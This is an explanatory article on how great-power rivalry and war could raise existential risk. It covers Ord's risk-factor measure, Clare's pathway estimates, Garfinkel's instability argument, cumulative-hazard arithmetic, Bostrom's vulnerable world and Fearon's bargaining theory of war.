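# Great-power conflict and existential risk: how instability between the most powerful states threatens the long-term future

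## How can conflict between great powers be an existential risk?

Great-power conflict is war or serious rivalry between the world's most powerful states. Historians and political scientists have studied it for centuries, because such wars redraw borders, topple governments and kill far more people than most others. Since about 2018, a small group of researchers, most of them from effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), have also studied it because they think it could raise the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects.

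The historical record gives that worry little direct support. According to *Great power conflict*, a problem profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the Second World War killed about 66 million people, or 3% of everyone alive, and Genghis Khan's conquests killed nearly a tenth of the world's population over two decades. Neither came near to ending the species, and the two world wars are not visible on a graph of world population. Yet 80,000 Hours now places great-power conflict among the top problems humanity will face as it develops advanced AI. In a 2018 talk, *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, Tse suggested that it might be one of the most important moral problems, one that people know about but have set aside for bad reasons.

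Conflict between great powers can be an existential risk partly because of modern weapons. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly paper, points out that war could hardly have caused human extinction before the last century, when science produced nuclear bombs and the means to coordinate their use on a wide scale. It expects later breakthroughs to allow worse. Humanity's survival of wars fought with cannon and horses is therefore weak evidence that it would survive the next one. War and the fear of war also change how states handle every other large danger, including engineered diseases and AI, so a rivalry could help cause a catastrophe that is not itself a war.

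### What the terms mean

A great power is a state with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them against its strongest rivals. There is no official list, but Tse counts the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. They hold vetoes, are the only formally recognised nuclear-weapon states, and together account for more than half of the world's military spending. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, lists the United States, China, Russia and India in its *Great power conflict report*. It chose them mainly by the expected size of their economies over this century, but included Russia for its nuclear arsenal and its readiness to use force abroad. 80,000 Hours uses the same four states and acknowledges that it left out Japan, Brazil, Pakistan and the larger European countries for practical reasons.

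Nedal, in *Risks From Great-Power Competition*, doubts that any single list of great powers suits every issue. The European Union is plainly a great power in economic regulation, but whether it is one in military security is questionable. Pakistan belongs in any discussion of nuclear proliferation because it has nuclear weapons, although its economy is a fraction of the size of India's. Japan matters for AI, but Nedal was unsure whether France or Britain does.

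These disagreements affect which possible wars are counted. Tse's list of five states gives ten possible pairs of enemies, but three of those pairs are close allies. The list of four states gives six pairs, including one missing from Tse's list: China and India, which have fought over their disputed border. The choice of states also depends on the risk being studied. Anyone worried about existing arsenals has to include Russia, while anyone worried about weapons not yet invented should care more about which countries lead in research, some of which may be small.

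A great-power war is direct, sustained fighting between the armed forces of two or more great powers, rather than through smaller allies. Stephen Clare, who wrote both the Founders Pledge report and the 80,000 Hours profile, counts a conflict as a war once it causes 1,000 battle deaths in a year. By this definition, a forecast of great-power war covers anything from a bad border clash to a nuclear exchange.

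International tension is a shared expectation among rival states that they may soon fight, which shapes their behaviour even if they never do. Clare took the idea from the political scientist Barry O'Neill. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine a tension meter that would have been at its maximum during the Second World War and low in the years after the Soviet Union fell. In 1974 Alan Newcombe and two colleagues proposed a similar measure, which would compare states' actual military spending with the amount a model predicted, but Clare found no one who had taken the proposal further. Tension can stay high for decades without a war, as it did from the late 1940s.

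An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gives this definition in *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security*, a forum post about the book, lists the forms such a catastrophe could take: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia from which it never escapes. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt and went on to flourish, even though it would be the worst event in history.

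### Direct risks and risk factors

A direct risk could itself cause an existential catastrophe, as a large enough asteroid could. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* follows Ord in defining a risk factor as anything that raises the probability of such a catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that lowers it. Tse compares risk factors to smoking, which causes death through lung cancer and other diseases. A doctor who looked only at the final disease would miss how many deaths smoking causes. Great-power war is a direct risk because a nuclear war might kill enough people to be an existential catastrophe. It is also a risk factor because states at odds with one another may rush dangerous technology or fail to cooperate against a pandemic.

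Ord's contribution was to make the size of a risk factor something one can state. Take the total existential risk over some period with the factor at its present level. Then take the total as it would be with the factor at its lowest possible level and everything else left to adjust. The difference is the factor's contribution:

contribution = P(catastrophe, factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe, factor at its lowest level)

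Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century is 6% from AI, 4% from engineered pandemics and 2% from nuclear war, and that only one of these can happen, so the total is 12%. If great-power war were impossible and everyone knew it, laboratories would be under less pressure to hurry and governments would share more information. The three figures might then fall to 5%, 3.4% and 1.6%, for a total of 10%. In this example, great-power war contributes two percentage points. Only 0.4 of a point comes through nuclear war, the one obviously military risk. The other 1.6 points are included in the figures for AI and pandemics, so a plain list of risks would not show that they come from great-power war.

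Contributions measured this way can't always be added together. If climate change contributed one point in the same invented world, removing both it and great-power war might lower the risk by two and a half points rather than three, because removing either one would prevent some of the same catastrophes.

Ord's estimate of how much great-power war adds to existential risk is a judgement, not the output of a model. Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and said in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *#72*, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that removing the chance of great-power war would remove something like a tenth of it. That is one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points, which Ord rounded in conversation to "something like a percentage point". The episode notes quote Ord as putting it at more than one point, well above asteroids, volcanoes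 and all other natural risks combined. Ord guessed that climate change, treated as a risk factor in the same way, contributes between 0.1 and 1 point.

Ord's thought experiment removes the fear of war as well as the fighting. He imagined pressing a button that rules out wars like the two world wars, with the Cold War "perhaps as a cold example", and expected the benefit to come from more international cooperation and less building of weapons. A button that stopped the fighting but left the suspicion and arms programmes in place would reduce existential risk less. Ord's figure therefore measures something different from the 80,000 Hours estimate of 0.05% to 2% this century, which covers catastrophes that a war directly causes and explicitly excludes the harm from broken-down coordination.

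Ord asked readers of *The Precipice* to take estimates like one in sixty as showing only the right order of magnitude, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a challenge to find faults in influential texts, praises the idea of risk factors but objects that nothing in the book shows that Ord relied on people with a proven record in forecasting. The four also know of no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and they could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none. Their objection is fair, but it applies to the inputs and not to the measure, which is an exact subtraction of two quantities that nobody can observe. Ord's figure is best read as a considered opinion that great-power war is among the larger contributors to existential risk.

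Ord also called the concept dangerous, because people could use it to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Better education, for example, probably lowers existential risk in some way, and so do many other good things. So anyone who argues that rivalry between great powers could make other dangers worse also has to explain how, and roughly by how much.

### Clare's three routes

Clare attempted this in 2022, sorting the ways from rivalry to catastrophe into three groups:

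- Tension makes other risks worse. States that expect to fight find it harder to cooperate against shared dangers, and they invest in weapons that could later go off by accident. No war need occur.
- War causes the catastrophe itself. The fighting escalates until nuclear weapons, or weapons that do not yet exist, kill everyone or break civilisation beyond repair.
- War leaves the survivors exposed. A weakened humanity meets a second disaster that it would otherwise have withstood, or a victorious state fixes bad values in place for good.

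Each route is a series of steps that must all happen, so its probability is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Clare's simplest case concerns the victor's values. Clare estimated a 1% chance that a great-power war would be followed by a worldwide totalitarian takeover, and a 1% chance that such a regime would then be permanent. Given a great-power war, the chance of both is one in 10,000.

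The most important chain of events in Clare's model involves future weapons and has three steps: someone invents a transformative military technology this century, some state deploys it, and the deployment causes an existential catastrophe. Clare thought the invention was more likely than not. He put the chance of deployment at 30% to 70% if a great-power war occurs and 5% to 30% if none does. He put the chance that deployment leads to a catastrophe at 0.5% to 25% with a war and 0.1% to 15% without one.

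With illustrative values from those ranges, the risk is 60% × 50% × 4% = 1.2% if there is a war and 60% × 15% × 2% = 0.18% if there isn't. The war adds only the difference, about one percentage point, because new weapons would pose some danger even in a peaceful century. Since the war may never happen, that difference must be multiplied by its probability. If the chance of war is one in three, the contribution is about a third of a percentage point.

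The same exercise shows a weakness of the method, which is that modest doubt about each step produces very large doubt about the product. If the chance of invention stays at 60%, the low ends of both remaining ranges for a world at war give 0.09%, while the high ends give 10.5%, more than a hundred times as much. Clare acknowledged this and expected further research to change some of the inputs by a factor of ten, but also thought that the routes differed so much in size that their ranking would mostly stay the same.

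Clare added the chains together and estimated a 1% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe from great-power war before 2100, almost all of it from future weapons. Clare noted that this is consistent with Ord's figure. The two estimates should not be counted as independent findings, because the earlier Founders Pledge model used the same kind of chains, and Founders Pledge calibrated it by comparing it with the few existing estimates.

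Clare's 2022 total includes no estimate for the tension route. Clare was unsure how large its effect is, and judged that a numerical model would not be useful because it was unclear whether the effect is even harmful on balance. Rivals may fail to agree on treaties and may rush new weapons into service. But they may also build better defences, which would help against accidents as well as attacks, and adopt different policies, which makes it less likely that every government makes the same mistake. Clare's example was Covid-19, which could have been worse if every country had copied the same poor response.

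That choice is defensible, but leaving a pathway out of the sum has the same effect on the total as setting it to zero. Founders Pledge had earlier included a separate pathway for catastrophes that global cooperation would otherwise have prevented, and found that most of the risk came from this pathway and from emerging technologies. Future weapons therefore dominate the 2022 model partly because of what Clare excluded. Several academics Clare consulted disliked the model for a related reason. It is a chain that runs in one direction, but a new weapon can raise the tension that led a state to build it.

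The estimated risk from a war weakening humanity before a second disaster is small, about one in 10,000 even if the war occurs. Ord had explained why such double disasters are usually unlikely. Two independent events with a one in 100 chance each have only a one in 10,000 chance of both happening, so this route poses a substantial risk only if war makes the second disaster much more likely.

### How the research developed

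Tse's 2018 talk in London covered most of the argument: the tobacco comparison, the distinction between direct and indirect paths to extinction, and the worry that countries racing for advanced AI would compromise on safety. Tse called for more research but gave no original estimate of the total risk. Nedal, who taught nuclear politics at Carnegie Mellon University, approached the subject from political science and emphasized indirect risks, especially the breakdown of cooperation when each state worries about who gains more from a deal. Ord's book, published in March 2020, added the measure and the figure.

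Founders Pledge published Clare's report in November 2021, and Clare began a series of forum posts drawn from it in February 2022. Clare had no academic training in international relations and relied on long literature reviews and conversations with about 20 experts. At that time 80,000 Hours had not settled its view. It rated great-power conflict a "potential highest priority area", according to EA Forum's *Great power conflict*, an index entry last edited in July 2022.

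80,000 Hours published its full profile in the summer of 2023, in the second year of Russia's war in Ukraine. In *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights* (2023), Clare reported two changes of mind. The earlier posts had probably set the chance of an extinction-level war too high. The profile partly offset this by giving more attention to wars that humanity survives but that alter its course by reshaping institutions and the balance of power. These wars replaced the exposed survivors as one of the three routes. The profile recommended working on the problem but ranked it below the organisation's highest priorities, because many people already work on it and it is hard to solve.

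80,000 Hours has since added a section on AI, arguing that a state might attack, or race ahead recklessly, if it feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. In its overall rating, it no longer compares the problem with higher priorities and now ties it to the arrival of advanced AI. This greater concern about AI has not yet changed its headline estimates from 2023, which put the chance of a great-power war by about 2050 at one in three and the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.05% to 2%.

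## What is the instability argument, and where could it fail?

The worry that AI could set great powers against each other predates the 80,000 Hours profile. Ben Garfinkel, later acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, raised it in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference in London that examined whether the usual reasons for working on AI held up. One of those reasons, which Garfinkel called the case from instability, was that competition over AI might bring on a permanently damaging war or collapse.

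In this debate, the world is unstable when a small shock or a foreseeable change could lead to a great-power war. An unstable world can still be at peace, as Europe was in the spring of 1914, before a single assassination that June led to war. Garfinkel used the term more broadly, to include terrorism and the damage that unemployment or inequality could do to a country's institutions.

### Garfinkel's premises and doubts

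Garfinkel did not number the steps, but the argument needs four:

1. The present system of states can break down into a very large war.
2. Such a war could do permanent damage.
3. Coming technology raises the chance of one.
4. People acting now can lower that chance.

All four have to be true. Someone who is 70% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 24% sure that all four are true. Garfinkel had doubts about every step, some in the talk and others in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023).

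Garfinkel's argument that a very large war is possible was mostly historical. He told the podcast that states have fought hugely destructive wars before, and that it is not clear why the present should be so different. He also gave the best-known reason it might be, which is nuclear weapons. Most people who study the Cold War think the two sides would have been more likely to fight each other directly if they had not both had nuclear weapons. Garfinkel found this plausible but said nobody can be very confident of it, because cause and effect are so hard to establish in international relations.

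Garfinkel thought the bar for permanent damage was high. He said a war that was mid-sized by historical standards might have no effect on the far future, though he admitted this view was "somewhat callous", since such a war could kill millions. But when answering a question after the talk, he said it would be difficult to put humanity's chance of recovering from a nuclear war above 99%. That leaves at least a 1% chance that it would not recover. Garfinkel valued even this rough lower bound because he could not give one for AI.

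The talk's discussion of instability is mostly about technology. Countries will compete for the economic and military benefits of AI, and this could shift the balance of power between them. New weapons could make accidental escalation easier or favour attack over defence. Governments are also more likely to misread what their rivals are doing when things are changing fast. Garfinkel called many of these concerns plausible but said that researchers had hardly studied them, so nobody should assume that AI will be destabilising. Five years later he described two of them, shifts in power and changes in military technology, as controversial among international relations scholars. According to a large literature, including the recent book *Destined for War*, a leading state is more likely to fight when a rival is about to overtake it. But it is hard to know whether any particular war would have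 happened without the rising rival.

Scholars have paid the subject more attention since then. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects papers the two institutions commissioned on how a race for human-level AI might affect stability, particularly between the United States and China. Whether AI would increase or reduce that stability is a large question of its own, and the existence of such a collection does not settle it.

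Garfinkel's deepest doubt was whether anyone can do anything. He argued that someone concerned with the far future needs leverage, which means finding something whose outcome could go either way and will then last. An important technology may not offer that. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the Industrial Revolution could probably have done little to make it turn out better for people today. On the podcast, Garfinkel gave the earlier example of farming. Farming societies could support more people and take land from hunter-gatherers, so even a 5,000-year moratorium on farming would only have postponed the change until somebody broke it. He thought it "completely plausible" that people can do nothing about some of the risks from AI.

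This objection is weaker when applied to a single crisis than to lasting peace. Farming spread through countless choices made under competitive pressure, whereas a few leaders decide whether to start a war, sometimes within days, and they can choose not to. In 1962 John F. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis with a compromise that included quietly removing American missiles from Turkey. Keeping the peace for centuries while each state could gain by breaking it is harder, and that task does resemble the moratorium on farming.

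None of this led Garfinkel to reject the argument. He knew of no cause with a decisive case for improving the far future, and he thought AI still compared well with the others because so few people worked on it. He also gave instability relatively more weight than when he first took up the subject. He said this might be an example of what he called justification drift, in which people stay committed to a cause while their reasons for it change. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview with him two years later, again treated political instability separately from lock-in and accidents.

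### The argument from cumulative risk

An older argument, which doesn't depend on new technology, is that even a small, unchanging chance of war will eventually lead to one. Bertrand Russell gave an early version to the British Parliament in 1945, in a speech quoted in the LessWrong forum's entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. "It is not enough to make war rare", Russell said. He argued that great wars had to be abolished, or London would one day be rubble. In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a mathematical certainty, but no nuclear war occurred in that time.

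The mathematics itself is simple. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Call it p. The chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − p. If p stays the same, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of at least one war in n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of war each year | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
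|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | over 99.9% |

At 1% a year, war becomes more likely than not after 69 years. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman estimated that the risk of nuclear deterrence failing is on the order of 1% a year, so a child born today, with a life expectancy of about 85 years, would have worse than even odds of avoiding a nuclear war. Hellman was trying to settle a disagreement between two former American defence secretaries. James Schlesinger believed that the country would need nuclear deterrence more or less for ever, while Robert McNamara believed that relying on it for so long would destroy nations. Hellman wrote that a yearly risk of one in a hundred million would be acceptable, but McNamara is right if the risk is 1%.

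Since no two nuclear powers have yet fought a nuclear war, Hellman looked at near misses. He compared the years to tosses of a coin that has so far always landed on tails but has sometimes teetered on its edge first. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thought 25% was a reasonable figure for the chance that the officer could have failed to dissuade him. Such numbers are guesses, but they use evidence that a count of nuclear wars would leave out.

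Matthew Rendall's *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022) draws the strongest conclusion from this reasoning. Rendall writes that any event with a chance above zero is "all but inevitable, given long enough", so the question about nuclear war is when it will happen. Both skill and luck have helped to prevent one, but even well-run airlines have occasional crashes. Rendall also thinks the present generation has a selfish reason to leave the problem alone, because it enjoys whatever protection deterrence gives while much of the expected harm falls on people not yet born.

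### When "sooner or later" fails

The formula assumes that p stays the same. Suppose instead that p starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% of its value each year, to 0.98% next year and 0.96% the year after. It never reaches zero, yet the chance that the war never happens is about 60%.

This is because the chance of never having the war is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each year: 0.99 × 0.9902 × 0.9904, and so on without end. When the yearly hazards are small, this product is close to e^(−H), where e is about 2.718 and H is the sum of all the hazards. A hazard that starts at p and shrinks by a fixed fraction r each year adds up to p/r. Here that is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, so the chance is about e^(−0.5), or 61%. If the hazard shrank by only 1% of itself each year, the sum would be 1 and the chance would fall to about 37%.

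*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Rudolf Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) shows that if the probability of war falls by a constant proportion each year, the eventual probability of war stays below one, whatever the starting probability. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye quotes a more hopeful example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and each year falls to 80% of what it was the year before, the total risk for all time is only 5%. Nye also repeats a popular argument that halving the risk every year would never get it to zero. This is true of the yearly risk, but if that risk started at 1%, the total would be about 2%.

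The improvement has to last. Avenhaus and colleagues found that war becomes certain again if the yearly reduction shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose the hazard falls by 2% in the first year and 1.9% in the second, with each cut 5% smaller than the one before. The hazard levels off at about 0.67% a year, and at that rate a war is more likely than not within roughly a century. A run of arms treaties followed by decades of stagnation would fit this pattern better than Garwin's.

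Even a war that is certain to happen eventually may be too far off to matter. If the annual risk were 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit, and war would be inevitable. But the cumulative chance of war would take around 10^30 years to reach 50%, and the universe is only about 10^10 years old. In Garwin's example and the 2% one, by contrast, most of the danger comes soon. In the 2% case, the chance of ever having the war is 39%, and 35 of those percentage points fall within the first hundred years. Slow improvement is therefore not a good reason to ignore the present century.

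Nye objects that the coin-toss comparison also treats each year as independent of the others. He argues that the scare of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 made the risk in 1963 lower than it would otherwise have been, so a near miss can make the next one less likely. That is true of the Cuban crisis, but a crisis can also leave behind more weapons and distrust. Hellman also believed that the risk had varied. He thought the worst month of 1962 probably held more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. He used a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

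Uncertainty about the annual risk of war also changes the long-run risk. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 2% or practically zero. The average is 1%, but the chance of war within a century is 43%, not the 63% that a known annual risk of 1% would give, because there is an even chance that the danger is negligible. Each peaceful year makes the near-zero figure a little more likely, so the risk people should expect would fall even if governments did nothing. Judgements about the annual risk can also swing with the news. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* describes how commentators' estimates rose sharply when Russia struck Kyiv after the destruction of the Kerch Bridge.

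A war would also not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. If Hellman's estimate of a 1% chance of war each year is right, and the chance of never recovering from one is 1%, which Garfinkel treated as a floor, then the chance of existential catastrophe is one in 10,000 a year. That is about 1% over a century, and it would take almost 7,000 years to reach 50%, which leaves plenty of time for the world to change. A 1% chance of existential catastrophe this century would still be very large compared with most dangers that governments prepare for.

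The cumulative argument shows that keeping the risk low is not enough if it stays level, which was Russell's point, but it does not show that catastrophe is inevitable. Rendall claims only that nuclear war is nearly certain over time if nothing is done. The aim, for Rendall, should be to gain enough time for political or technological change to remove the danger.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Shrinking the hazard every year would be hard even if technology never changed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if an invention suddenly raised it. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some have been grey, for moderately harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one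 yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. A world in that condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
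- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems of coordination, least of all where states think their vital security is at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the present condition semi-anarchic because there is plenty of law within states but little that binds the strongest of them. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is well below extinction, so evidence that the world is vulnerable in this sense would not by itself show that humanity faces an existential catastrophe.

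Some of his black balls would let a single person destroy a city. He calls the one most relevant to great powers "safe first strike", and it starts from nuclear history. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines helped most, because nobody could expect to find and sink them all at once. Before then, American war plans had favoured striking first in a crisis much more.

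Bostrom then imagines that submarines were easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could destroy other weapons over a much wider area, and that launches were very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would destroy the other and would survive, or believe it could survive, more or less unharmed. Neither government would need to be reckless or want conquest to strike first.

The safer it is to strike first, the less suspicion it takes to make a first strike look worthwhile. If a state would lose F by striking first and S if its enemy did so, and it thinks the probability of an imminent enemy strike is q, then its expected loss from waiting is q × S. Striking first looks better once q is greater than F/S. When both sides can retaliate, striking first is nearly as ruinous as being struck. With F at 90 and S at 100, a leader would have to be more than 90% sure of an attack. If striking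 first were safe, F might be 5, and a suspicion of just over 5% would be enough. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives each side a further reason to be suspicious.

Nuclear submarines made the real Cold War safer than this, but Bostrom suggests that biological weapons, swarms of killer drones or AI might one day recreate the problem. He also imagines a world where conquest is profitable. Many scholars believe conquest has become less profitable in modern economies and that this has helped keep the peace. New technology could make land or raw materials valuable enough to fight over again.

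### Crises, arms races and shifting power

The possibility of a safe first strike is an example of crisis instability, in which each side in a confrontation has a reason to attack before the other does. This instability can make war likely between states that did not want to fight a week earlier. The remedy is to build weapons that can survive an attack, so that neither side gains much by striking first.

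Arms-race instability builds up in peacetime. It comes from the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, Bostrom notes that a large enough number of hardened missile silos could assure one side that it could retaliate, but so many missiles would also threaten the other side with a first strike. The two superpowers had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them at the peak in 1986.

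A race between powerful states can be dangerous even if it never leads to fighting. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what the scientists would have done if the calculations had shown a 1% chance, and they had needed another ten years of study to be sure. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany was not waiting, so they might have gone ahead.

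Shifting power creates a third kind of instability, which arises when one state is expected to become much stronger than another soon. The declining state may consider a preventive war, meaning a war started to stop a rival from becoming stronger rather than to meet an immediate attack, even if its own weapons are safe today. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a forum essay, uses the term "fundamental instability" for both this case and the loss of second-strike capability, meaning that no peaceful arrangement remains that everyone has an interest in keeping. Both situations fit that description, but they leave different amounts of time to act. A leader afraid of a surprise attack may have minutes to decide, while one who fears being outmatched in ten years has time to negotiate. Why negotiation might still fail is a question about the causes of war in general.

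A measure that reduces one kind of instability can leave another untouched or make it worse. For a time the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. This protected its ability to retaliate, but it was expensive and raised the risk of accidental or unauthorised attacks. Submarines were a better solution, but they offer little reassurance to a state that expects its rival to learn how to find them. It therefore matters which kind of instability someone means when they call AI or any other technology destabilising, and Garfinkel's list includes all three.

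### Does lasting safety need a world government?

Bostrom's answer to safe first strike is global governance strong enough to bind every state. The solution then becomes trivial, he writes, because a global institution could forbid the destructive use of the technology. For nuclear weapons, this could mean dismantling all of them under inspections as intrusive as necessary, or leaving a few with that institution in case someone cheated. Better policing within each country would not solve the problem and might do harm, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

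Rendall agrees that states could disarm under an international government with the power to enforce it, but he thinks they care more about other things, such as sovereignty. Bostrom adds that countries can take decades to negotiate an agreement, and a dangerous invention may give them far less time. He doubts that they would respond adequately once the danger was obvious, because everyone could see the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and the superpowers still disarmed only a little.

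But the solution is trivial only because it assumes an institution able to compel the United States, China and Russia, and creating one would require already having overcome the rivalry that makes them dangerous. Bostrom has in mind narrow powers that would cover great-power conflict, arms races and the most dangerous technologies, and could leave most other matters to individual countries. He notes that one dominant superpower could, in theory, exercise these powers. However, a contest for that position is one of the likelier ways to start a great-power war.

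Defenders of deterrence think the world can manage without such an institution. The researcher Sam Winter-Levy, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, explained that nuclear theorists conventionally believe nuclear weapons change how states compete but do not end coercion or even the risk of war. On this view, the outcome depends more on who is willing to run greater risks than on who has more weapons or a bigger economy. Nye defends deterrence on conditions, including that states work to reduce their reliance on it over time. He warns that a state that disarmed alone could embolden aggressors, and that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb. He also argues that people today owe their descendants roughly equal chances of survival, not a world without risk.

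The theorists Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman take the long absence of nuclear war as evidence that deterrence is reliable. Rendall replies that a long absence is what one would expect of any rare event, and simple arithmetic supports him. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of seeing no war in 75 years would still be 47%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 93%. The peaceful record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, which is some evidence for that figure but far too little to justify relying on deterrence for centuries.

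A better reply is that states may gradually stop wanting to fight. Some political scientists believe that developed countries were already turning away from major war before nuclear weapons existed. Rendall, who is pessimistic about deterrence, puts his hope in this kind of change. Even the prospect of war seems to have vanished within Western Europe and North America, and perhaps in southern South America, and the same could happen elsewhere. Bostrom also says that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

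This is a political version of the shrinking hazard, so it also requires the risk to keep falling. The Concert of Europe, an arrangement among the great powers to manage their disputes after Napoleon's defeat, lasted only about 40 years before the Crimean War. Rendall thinks a peace with deeper foundations is more promising, and cites the near absence of war between established democracies. China and Russia are not democracies, so it is unclear how much that finding can help with the rivalries that matter most.

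World government also carries a risk, because it would be what Bostrom calls a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, people would have no other country to flee to or learn from, and the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Better surveillance would also make rebellion harder. Bostrom mentions these dangers but does not weigh them against the benefits, which he says is outside the scope of his paper. The economist Robin Hanson, an admirer of Bostrom, observed in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Bostrom has consistently pointed out future problems where more governance could help.

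A permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, so its risk can be compared with the risk from war. Suppose again that nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that humanity would have a 1% chance of never recovering. A world government that ended war altogether would be safer only if its own chance of becoming a permanent tyranny were below one in 10,000 a year. If the chance of war were already shrinking by 2% of itself each year, this standard would be much harder to meet, because the total risk from war over all time would be only about 0.5%. The government's total risk of becoming a permanent tyranny would have to stay below that for as long as it lasted. This comparison leaves out the deaths in wars from which humanity would recover, and preventing them may be the strongest reason to want such a government anyway.

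## Why would states fight a war that leaves them all worse off?

Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some settlement that both sides would have preferred, yet wars keep happening. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. The puzzle applies even when a state fears a rising rival, because the two governments often have years to negotiate and both know that a war would be ruinous.

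Fearon thought that most of the usual explanations for war don't explain why states fight when they could settle. A government may go to war because it expects to gain more than it loses, but it would gain even more by getting the same result without fighting. Anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to stop them from using force, explains why war is possible, but not why two governments would choose something so destructive over a bargain.

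### The range of possible deals

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a stretch of territory, and can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. The fighting itself leaves A worse off by a and B worse off by b, in the same units as the prize.

On average, war gives A p − a, so A prefers any larger share to fighting. B wins with probability 1 − p, so war gives B 1 − p − b. If A's share in a deal is x, then B gets 1 − x, and B prefers the deal as long as x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

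p − a < x < p + b

The width of this range is a + b, the total cost of the war, so as long as fighting costs anything, there are deals that both sides prefer to war. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

A difference in strength shifts the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, but doesn't eliminate it. A state with a 90% chance of winning can demand about 90% of the prize, and its weaker neighbour would still do better to concede that much than to fight. A strong state's ability to win therefore doesn't fully explain why it attacked. Something must also have kept the two sides from finding a deal or trusting that it would hold.

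### Secrets and bluffs

One obstacle is overconfidence on both sides. If both players in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split could satisfy both. In general, the range disappears if the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning exceeds 1 by at least the total cost of war.

Rational leaders can disagree about the odds of winning a war if each knows things that the other does not. They could share what they know, agree on the odds and settle, but Fearon argues that both have reasons to mislead. A weak state may get a better deal by seeming strong, and a strong one may need to hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan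 had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims of strength, and Japan would have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it.

States that agree about the odds of winning can still misjudge how much the other is willing to suffer. Suppose A and B have equal chances of winning a prize worth 1, war would cost A 0.1, and A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. A can demand 0.6, which B will accept in either case, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its cost is 0.4. The larger demand gives A an even chance of getting 0.9 or a war worth 0.4, for an average of 0.65. That is better than a certain 0.6, so a rational A will accept a 50% chance of war.

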